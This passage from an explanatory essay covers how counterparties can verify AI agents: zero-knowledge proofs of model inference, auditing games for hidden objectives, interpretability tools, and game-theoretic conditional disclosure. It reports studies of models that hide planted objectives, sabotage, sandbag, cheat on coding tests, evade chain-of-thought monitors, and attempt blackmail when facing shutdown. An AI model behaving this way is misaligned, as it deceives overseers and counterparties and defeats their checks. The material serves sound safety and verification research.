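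With each answer, the provider sends a proof of a statement that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes as

y = F(W, x, r).

Here y is the answer, W the weights that the published root commits to, x the prompt, r a seed that the provider did not choose, and F the exact procedure for running the model. The verifier can check the proof without seeing W.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that

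A × B = C, with A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3] and C = [4 6; 10 13],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 12. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, say (5, 7), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, B turns (5, 7) into (10, 26), and A turns that into (62, 134). On the right, C gives (62, 141). The results differ, so the claim is false. For large matrices this takes far less work than a full multiplication, and a wrong result almost never survives a random choice from billions of possible numbers. In real systems the verifier doesn't see the matrices. The prover commits to an encoded version of every number in the calculation, and the verifier's random challenges test whether the numbers satisfy all the required equations.

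The equations hold between whole numbers, so F can't depend on how a particular chip rounds. Solberg therefore converts each model into a version that uses only integers, and the provider has to serve that version. The integer version isn't quite the same as the original. On a standard text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A counterparty relying on earlier safety tests of the original would have to repeat them on the integer version.

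Proving times have fallen considerably since zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM needed about 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. The table also includes Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it.

| System | Model and parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | about 15 minutes | yes |
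| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | no |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | no |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen3, 30 billion, partly active | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, partly active | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds | yes |

"Partly active" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they take less computation to run and to prove. FlashProve uses about 16 billion of Maverick's 401 billion parameters. I calculated FlashProve's time from the reported speed of 111 tokens a second on one GPU.

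Karvonen and colleagues argued in 2025 that proofs were impractical because zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Their figure assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas one Sable proof covers a whole answer. Some other published speeds should be treated with caution. *NanoZK* (2026) projects its figure of about two minutes for the small model GPT-2 from measurements on smaller networks. Proofs of training are also getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for a 512-token challenge, not a whole training run.

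A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, which is too much for a service that answers millions of casual questions. But Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, so two companies negotiating a million-dollar contract could easily afford to prove every message.

Keeping the weights secret is a bigger obstacle. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and after about 19,000 proofs a verifier could work out the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Neither setting detects a missing ending, so an offer ending in "subject to board approval"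 would still pass if those words were removed.

Song tries to avoid the integer version by proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation as the service actually ran it. The provider commits to its hidden system prompt and sampling rule as well as the weights, which makes the method suitable for agents. At the default settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Reducing that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch providers that cheat to save money, and explicitly excludes small changes to an answer, which would include changing "reject" to "accept" in a negotiation. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, whose prototype took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

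### What a dishonest provider could still change

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | a reference copy or trusted service to query | under $1 per audit in 2024 | the provider swaps models for a few requests, or only for the important one |
| Recomputing answers | the weights, the full conversation and, for checks on word choice, the seed | one fast run for each checked answer | unchecked answers, and changes small enough to pass as rounding |
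| AFTUNE | hashes from the provider, and trust in a TEE | 11 to 28% more training time for a 14-billion-parameter model, and much storage | unchecked blocks, and changes hidden by 16-bit rounding |
| Zero-knowledge proof | a commitment to the weights, and the proof | roughly 40 to 90 times the normal computation | anything the proved statement leaves out |

The upper end of the last cost range is Song's figure for FlashProve. For a high-value deal between companies with private agents, a zero-knowledge proof that covers every token looks like the best choice, provided the weights stay hidden and the model is no larger than those in the first table. Recomputation by an agreed auditor is cheaper and probably good enough for most commercial deals. Sampling suits customers who want to know whether they are getting roughly what they pay for. It can't certify a service because, as *Real Money,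 Fake Models* notes, it compares only the answers someone has collected.

Even a proof for every message leaves several of the five claims unproven. The principal can still replace the model between messages, and the swap would be detected only when the next proof failed. The proof also doesn't show that the model's answer determines what happens, or that no second agent is working against the deal.

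None of these methods reveals the model's objective. A model might have learned in training to honour every contract under $10 million and cheat on larger ones. Its answers would still match the reference copy's, because the reference copy has the same habit. Recomputation would give the same tokens, and every proof would be valid, including the proof for the message in which it cheats. The methods help only if someone has already examined those exact weights and found good reason to trust them, because the counterparty then knows that this finding applies to the model it is dealing with.

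## Searching a model's weights for a hidden objective

Suppose a counterparty has the weights of the other side's model, and a certificate or proof shows that these are the weights in use. It can run the model on any input, record every number the model computes, and change some of those numbers to see the effect. But an objective learned in training isn't written out anywhere in the model's billions of weights, so the counterparty has to infer it.

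Nobody can measure how well such a search works on a model whose objective is unknown. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant an objective in a model and have other people, who don't know what it is, look for it.

### A model trained to please its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic. The game builds on a common training method in which a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly.

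*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the planted objective. Training taught the model that reward models have a fixed set of exploitable biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It also taught the model to satisfy those biases and to hide this from users.

An auditor who notices that a model put chocolate in a banana bread recipe has found one of the model's habits. To find its objective, the auditor must work out why it added the chocolate. The right explanation also predicts the bottled water and other habits the auditor hasn't seen yet.

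The game tested auditors with black-box access (sending text and reading the replies) and with white-box access, which includes the model's internal numbers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the game many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early ideas. When a program pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. In one run, an agent guessed from the model's internal features that the model recommended bottled water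 too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Auditing one model can't show how often audits succeed in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

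Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger form of training, which produced four models for each behaviour and 56 in total. After the stronger form, confession rates were 1 to 2%.

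The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
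| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |

The last three methods need only text, and without the helper they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models with the stronger training.

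Tools that read a model's internals did help expose particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal numbers down into recognisable topics, raised that to eight. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal numbers in words, raised it to 14. The two best text methods each reached 15.

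How the model acquired and hid its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A counterparty would also need to know how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench can't show this, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. An agent that gets ten guesses and never has to answer "nothing" would report a planted behaviour even in every model without one.

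In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a human researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. He classified all five correctly. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur, because the incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others when it summarized them.

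With three successes out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence. The researchers also hadn't trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing. The human auditor put the chance of sabotage by the harmless models below 50%, which was enough to win the game but far from the 98% confidence that a high-stakes deal requires.

The way researchers build test models can make detection tools look worse or better than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. One interpretability tool, the logit lens, recovered the quirk more easily from models that had kept their general abilities (the rank correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.76). Tests on models damaged by clumsy training may therefore understate how well this tool works. But training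 on invented documents left traces in the models' internal numbers that revealed some quirks, and a real hidden objective may leave no such traces.

### What would count as evidence of an objective

Evidence that a model has an objective should predict what the model will do in cases the auditor hasn't tried, and should be hard to obtain from a model that lacks the objective.

Questioning the model takes the least effort, but its confessions can be false. Models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. A confession is useful evidence if it names a specific behaviour that the auditor can then observe, and if similar models don't make the same confession under the same pressure.

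Training data shows what a model could have learned. Thousands of documents about the biases of reward models would be a strong lead for an auditor. The auditor would still have to show that the model acts on that information, since training data covers many subjects that don't become the model's goals.

A sparse autoencoder works on activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. It approximates a list of activations h as a sum of a few features out of many thousands,

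h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where most of the strengths a are zero. Researchers label each feature f by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature labelled "AI regulation" will naturally be active when someone asks about AI regulation. It becomes interesting if it is active in a conversation about cooking, and it becomes evidence of an objective if suppressing it changes the model's decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder correctly showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

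A probe is a simpler tool. The auditor records a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, during honest and dishonest answers, then finds a weighted sum of them that is high for the dishonest ones. That sum can then be used to score new answers. To count as evidence against a rival's model, a probe would have to work on a kind of dishonesty that the auditor didn't use to fit it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a game with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Probes looked promising only after the game, when the auditors already knew which models were underperforming on purpose. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that probes would have won the game for the auditors.

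In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor when the model's explanations can't be trusted. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one illustrative case, the model violates a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models explained their rule truthfully, others gave no explanation, and the rest confidently gave a false one, for example that the user was unauthorised and had made a complex request. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions.

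When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were missing or false, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the decision. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit, and mostly showed which facts were in the input, whether or not the decision depended on those facts.

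Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here, I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the model's answers and explanations reveal, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool only repeats what an auditor could learn by asking the model, I is zero and so is the gain. A gain of five points requires at least 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. The rules in this experiment depended on at most four facts, and the auditor knew which ten facts could matter. A counterparty looking for an unknown objective in a large model has a much harder job.

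### Concepts that a model doesn't put into words

The most promising recent result comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who read a model's activations as lists of words. At every layer, a language model's activations for each token are a list of numbers, h. After the last layer, a fixed table W turns h into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies W to h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The output is often gibberish, because earlier layers encode information differently.

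Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in h at a given layer changes the final list, both for the current token and for later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts, which gives a table J for each layer, and compute

scores = W · norm(J · h),

where "norm" rescales the numbers as the model itself would. The highest scores belong to words that these activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

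In the model from the 2025 auditing game, the lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even for questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model trained without the objective. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

A counterparty should be careful with this result, because the researchers already knew the objective and counted two words that fit it. Most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice the odd ones. The words that appear can also depend on the prompt. In another model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared for ordinary coding requests but not for other prompts. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all strategic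 reasoning.

One of their experiments tests how a concept affects behaviour. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the activations. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good record had depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in the great majority of runs. This kind of intervention is much more useful to a counterparty than a list of suggestive words, because it shows which internal concepts the behaviour depends on.

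### When written reasoning reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read it without special tools. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI uses the term monitorability for the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card describes the change as a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's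 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model encoded hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

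Future models may reveal even less. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

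The worst results required an instruction to evade, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer but not for a counterparty, because the prover could have given the model that instruction or trained it to behave the same way without one.

### Why a rival's model is harder to audit

A developer auditing its own model has the training data, earlier versions of the model and the means to train a comparison model. Anthropic's agents relied on the training data, and Gurnee and colleagues relied on a comparison model. A counterparty has these only if the prover supplies them, and must then check that they are genuine. A certificate like the one Chantasantitam and colleagues built could link a dataset to the finished weights, but someone would still have to search the dataset.

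The developer is also looking mainly for accidental objectives, which aren't designed to be hard to find. A rival may have chosen its objective deliberately and prepared the model for the audit. AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because differences in training alone produced the gap between 51.3% and 22.2%, with the same 14 behaviours in each group. A company or state that expected an inspection could put far more effort into preparing its model than the AuditBench researchers did.

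*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, even with the full weights and training data. So even with better tools, a search that finds nothing can't prove that a rival's model has no hidden behaviour.

An honest prover can make its model easier to search by volunteering its data and earlier versions of the model, or by using a smaller model for the deal. Refusing is only weak evidence of guilt, because a company also has commercial reasons to keep its data and models secret.

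### What a clean audit is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective that would lead them to cheat. An audit catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 honest models. This leaves 880 models that pass, of which 855 are honest and 25, or 2.8%, have a hidden objective.

If the audit catches only 20%, it misses 80. Then 80 of 935 clean models have a hidden objective, or 8.6%. In general, with a share h of models that have a hidden objective, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

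P(hidden objective after a clean audit) = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

The 75% matches the share of teams that won the 2025 game, but four teams examining one model provide only weak evidence for a detection rate. The 20% is close to the average for the hardest group in AuditBench. The other two numbers are assumptions.

Neither audit is good enough for a deal in which being cheated means losing 100. That deal requires 98% confidence, so the chance of a hidden objective can be at most 2%, even if everything else about the agent is certain. The weaker audit also flags more models without a hidden objective (45) than with one (20).

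The verifier can, however, trust partially by limiting how much it stands to lose. The table shows the largest loss from cheating at which cooperation is still worthwhile, using the earlier payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Audit, with a clean result | Chance of a hidden objective | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 17 |
| Catches 20% | 8.6% | 20 |
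| Catches 75% | 2.8% | 67 |
| Two independent audits, each catching 75% | 0.8% | 259 |

The weak audit barely changes what the verifier can risk, while the better one allows a deal about four times as large. A good audit can also make a small deal possible between parties that distrust each other. A verifier that sees a 70% chance of a hidden objective will refuse even the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because it needs to be at least one-third confident that there is none. A clean result from the better audit raises that confidence from 30% to 62%, which is enough for it to cooperate.

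The better audit would also deter a principal in that game from planting an objective, since an audit with a 5% false alarm rate has to catch only about 53% of cheats to do so. Deterrence can't prevent an objective that the developer doesn't know its model has.

The last row of the table depends on the two audits being independent. If no available tool could detect a quarter of hidden objectives, the same 25 models would pass both audits, and the chance of a hidden objective would stay at about 3% however often the verifier repeated them. Using different methods helps somewhat. In AuditBench, the agent found a concern for animal welfare through ordinary chat in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of deferring in 41. A verifier that can run two audits should therefore give the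 second one to auditors with different tools.

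## Two countries near war, and disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

A principal may refuse an inspection its agent would pass, because the inspectors would also learn facts they could use against the principal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can reveal such facts on the condition that the counterparty's program commits it to using them in an agreed way.

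DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example is a model of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory. If country 2 refuses, they fight and the winner takes the whole territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. The paper uses symbols for the payoffs, but suppose for illustration that the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak.

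### An offer that only a weak country accepts

A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.2. Each accepts any share at least that large, so country 1's only sensible offers are 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives country 1's payoff first.

| Share offered to country 2 | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | war: 0.2, 0.6 | peace: 0.8, 0.2 |
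| 0.6 | peace: 0.4, 0.6 | peace: 0.4, 0.6 |

Let q be the probability, in country 1's eyes, that country 2 is strong. The low offer brings country 1 an average of 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q), and the safe offer always brings it 0.4. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, give the general condition for the safe offer to be at least as good:

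q ≥ (p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

Here p_S and p_W are the strong and weak country's chances of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war.

If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, it offers a share of 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. In the war, country 1 gets 0.2 on average and country 2 gets 0.6, so both would have preferred a peaceful split that gave country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8. Country 2 can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak country would announce the same thing.

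### Why silence usually counts as bad news

Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength. Economists have a general reason to expect it to, called unraveling, which goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose three sellers have machines worth 10, 20 and 30, and each can prove its machine's value for free. If all three stay silent, a buyer will pay the average, 20. The owner of the best machine does better by proving that it is worth 30. The two remaining machines are worth 15 on average, so the owner of the one worth 20 proves its value too. The buyer then knows that the last machine is worth 10, even if its owner stays silent.

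The argument can fail if proof is expensive, or if the buyer isn't sure that the seller has any proof to give. People also don't always behave as it predicts. According to *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025), participants in experiments with a single relevant fact often withhold bad news, and those on the other side interpret their silence too optimistically.

DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that if an inspection revealed only the strength of country 2's army, a strong country would agree to it and a refusal would identify a weak one. But the strong country has very little incentive to agree. Once country 1 knows that country 2 is strong, it offers exactly 0.6, which is what country 2 expects from fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of situation, in which the side that receives the information can leave the discloser no better off than if it had walked away.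 In some equilibria the discloser does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

The example then adds a weak point that disclosure would reveal. It is in either the north or the south of country 2, and country 1 considers the two equally likely. Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.2, while if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. But inspectors who assess the army will also see where the weak point is. If a strong country 2 lets them in, it gets an offer of 0.6 and then loses 0.2 in the attack, which leaves it with 0.4. It can get 0.6 by keeping them out and fighting, so it refuses the inspection, just as a weak country would. Country 1 can therefore no longer infer from a refusal that country 2 is weak.

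Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet proved in 2014 that full disclosure is guaranteed when there is no cycle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. The weak point creates such a cycle, because a country that is vulnerable in the north would like to pass for one vulnerable in the south, and vice versa.

If Country 2 could prove its strength while keeping its weak point secret, it would not need anything more elaborate. Inspectors may similarly need to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The audits that Schnabl and colleagues built make this kind of check possible for software, because the enclave releases only an overall test result.

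But partial disclosure isn't always enough. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain, and their strength, from 0 to 1, depends on how high the camp is. If the village and an invader can't agree on how to divide some land, the invader sends paratroopers to where it thinks the camp is, and the village wants them to land far from its houses. The village can prove any true statement about the camp's location. With war costs of 0.1 on each side, only villages with a strength above about 0.38 disclose it. Weaker villages stay silent and fight, even though some settlement would leave those with a strength between about 0.18 and 0.38 no worse off and the invader better off.

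### A device that reveals facts only to its match

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, each side learns its own private facts (its "type") and then chooses a device, which is a rule for what to disclose and what to do, depending on the other side's device. Both sides submit their devices simultaneously, and the game guarantees that the devices are carried out.

```
Device(other device, own type):
    if the other device is the agreed one:
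        disclose own type
        play the agreed move, given everyone's type
    else:
        disclose nothing to the other side
        carry out the punishment
```

In the war example, the agreed plan gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning and rules out a sneak attack. When both countries submit the agreed device, country 2's device reveals that country 2's army is strong and that its weak point is in the north. Country 1's device then offers a share of 0.7 and does not attack the north. If country 1 instead submits a device that makes the same offer and then attacks, country 2's device detects the difference, reveals nothing and refuses every offer.

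Each country's device has to read the other's before disclosing anything. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that reveal their owner's type unconditionally and punish anyone who doesn't reveal theirs in return. With such a device, the other side would learn where to attack before it could be punished for not disclosing.

The devices also avoid circular reasoning, because they check only which device the other side has submitted. If country 2 instead disclosed only when country 1 cooperated, and country 1 cooperated only when country 2 disclosed, the two rules would not determine what happens. Because the check ignores behavior, the devices, like CliqueBot, punish a different device even if it would behave identically.

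### Which agreements the devices can support

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to results showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Let t stand for all the players' types, μ for the agreed plan, τ for the punishment and u_j for player j's payoff. A set of payoffs is feasible if some plan produces it. It is individually rational if, for every player j and every type that j might have,

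E[u_j(t, μ)] ≥ max over a of E[u_j(t, a, τ)].

The left side is what j expects from the agreement. The right side is the most j can expect from any move a when the others punish it as hard as they can and it doesn't know their types. The theorem is then

equilibrium payoffs = feasible payoffs ∩ individually rational payoffs.

An agreement can be an equilibrium exactly when the players can carry it out and no type of any player would do better by facing the punishment.

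The proof first shows that each device has the information it needs. If all the devices match, everyone learns everyone's type, and the plan can depend on all the types. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose to each other, so they can coordinate a punishment, but the deviator learns nothing. The right side of the inequality therefore limits what the deviator can get, so no player gains by deviating. For the converse, any equilibrium payoff is feasible. If a player of some type expected less than they could secure against the punishment, they would submit a different device and secure that amount.

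*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) had earlier proved a similar result for players who can commit conditionally but can't prove their types. That theorem requires a third condition, incentive compatibility, meaning that no type would gain by being treated as another. The war agreement violates this condition because a weak country 2 gets 0.3 and would prefer the 0.7 meant for a strong one. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because disclosure in their game is verifiable, so a weak country can stay silent but can't prove that it is strong.

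Without proof, a peaceful agreement would have to give the other country the same share whether it was strong or weak. A share of 0.6 would leave country 1 with 0.4. If country 1 thought the other country was only 20% likely to be strong, it would refuse, because it could average 0.52 by fighting every time. Whether disclosure is needed depends on that probability, though. If country 1 thought the other country was at least as likely to be strong as weak, devices that committed country 1 to offering 0.6 to either type could keep the peace without any inspection.

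The theorem allows bad agreements as well as good ones. The table shows four possible outcomes when country 1 thinks the other country is 20% likely to be strong, and all four satisfy the theorem's conditions.

| Outcome | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original game without devices | 0.6, after a war | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| War against both types | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
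| A share equal to the chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| A share of 0.7 if strong and 0.2 if weak | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

The third row shows DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan, which prevents the war but leaves country 1 worse off than if neither country had a device. Country 1 still accepts the plan because country 2's device would otherwise refuse every offer, even one that a weak country would normally accept. Compared with the original game, the outcome in the fourth row is better for country 1 and no worse for either type of country 2.

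Two companies could use such devices in a contest where both spend money and only one wins, such as lobbying for a licence. The earlier version of the paper considers two firms that each value a prize at between 0 and 1, with each firm knowing only its own value. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its value v, and each spends v²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 spends 0.32 and wins, while a rival with a value of 0.6 spends 0.18 and loses. With conditional disclosure, they could agree that the firm with the higher value spends 0.01 and the other spends nothing. The winner's gain would rise from 0.48 to 0.79, and the loser would save 0.18. Without verification, the agreement would fail because the firm with the lower value would exaggerate its value.

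Both sides have to choose the same agreement beforehand. If country 1's device is set to give a strong country 2 only 0.62 and country 2's device is set to accept no less than 0.78, the devices don't match and the countries fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses this problem for games without private information. Each player's program starts with a default demand. If the defaults are incompatible and both programs propose the same improvement on the result, they switch to it. For example, two countries about to fight could accept a lottery that gives each the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. If country 2 is strong, a lottery that gives it a 70% chance would spare both sides the 0.1 loss from fighting.

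Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player never loses by using a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes (those where no player can do better without another doing worse). The guarantee helps two assistants that would otherwise insist on different meeting times and never meet, but it doesn't help in the war example, because each side's worst efficient split leaves it no better off than war.

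### A version with programs that simulate each other

To avoid requiring identical devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend epsilon-grounded FairBot, which usually simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Their program, ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, decides both whether to disclose its type and which move to make. Before disclosing, and again before making the agreed move, it simulates the other programs to check that they would disclose their types and play their parts. With more than two players, it also discloses to players that join in a punishment, since they need the information to carry it out.

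Each simulated program simulates the others on both questions, so with two players the number of simulations can double at every level, reaching about a thousand after ten levels. FairBot avoids an endless chain by cooperating unconditionally with probability ε, but if a thousand simulations each made that choice separately, they would almost never all stop together. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore add a shared random signal, which gives every simulation at the same level the same random number between 0 and 1. The chain ends when the numbers for two levels in a row are below ε. Two levels are needed because a program can't make the agreed move until another has disclosed the type that move depends on.

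A program can't determine from the signal which level it is on, so it can't use the signal to distinguish a simulation from the real game.

When all players use this program, they carry out the agreement with certainty. A player who switches to another program can gain at most

δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. In the war example, u is 1.05, which country 1 gets if it has the whole territory and its sneak attack succeeds. With ε at 1%, δ is 1.05 × 0.0203, or about 0.021. The bound arises because a cheat escapes punishment only if one of the first two random numbers is below ε, which happens about 2% of the time.

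A smaller ε leaves less to gain from cheating but makes the chain longer. The average wait for two low numbers in a row is 1/ε + 1/ε² levels. At an ε of 10%, that is 110 levels, but δ is about 0.25, a quarter of the territory. At 1%, it is 10,100 levels. The number of simulations doubles at each level, and no computer could run anywhere near that many levels, so a practical version would have to store and reuse answers.

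The bound also limits only the cheat's gain, not country 2's loss. With probability ε, the program discloses its type even to a cheat, so country 2 sometimes exposes its weak point to a country that will attack it. If country 2 loses 0.2 in an attack and ε is 1%, its expected loss is only 0.002. But if it lost 100, its expected loss would be about 1, as much as the whole territory is worth.

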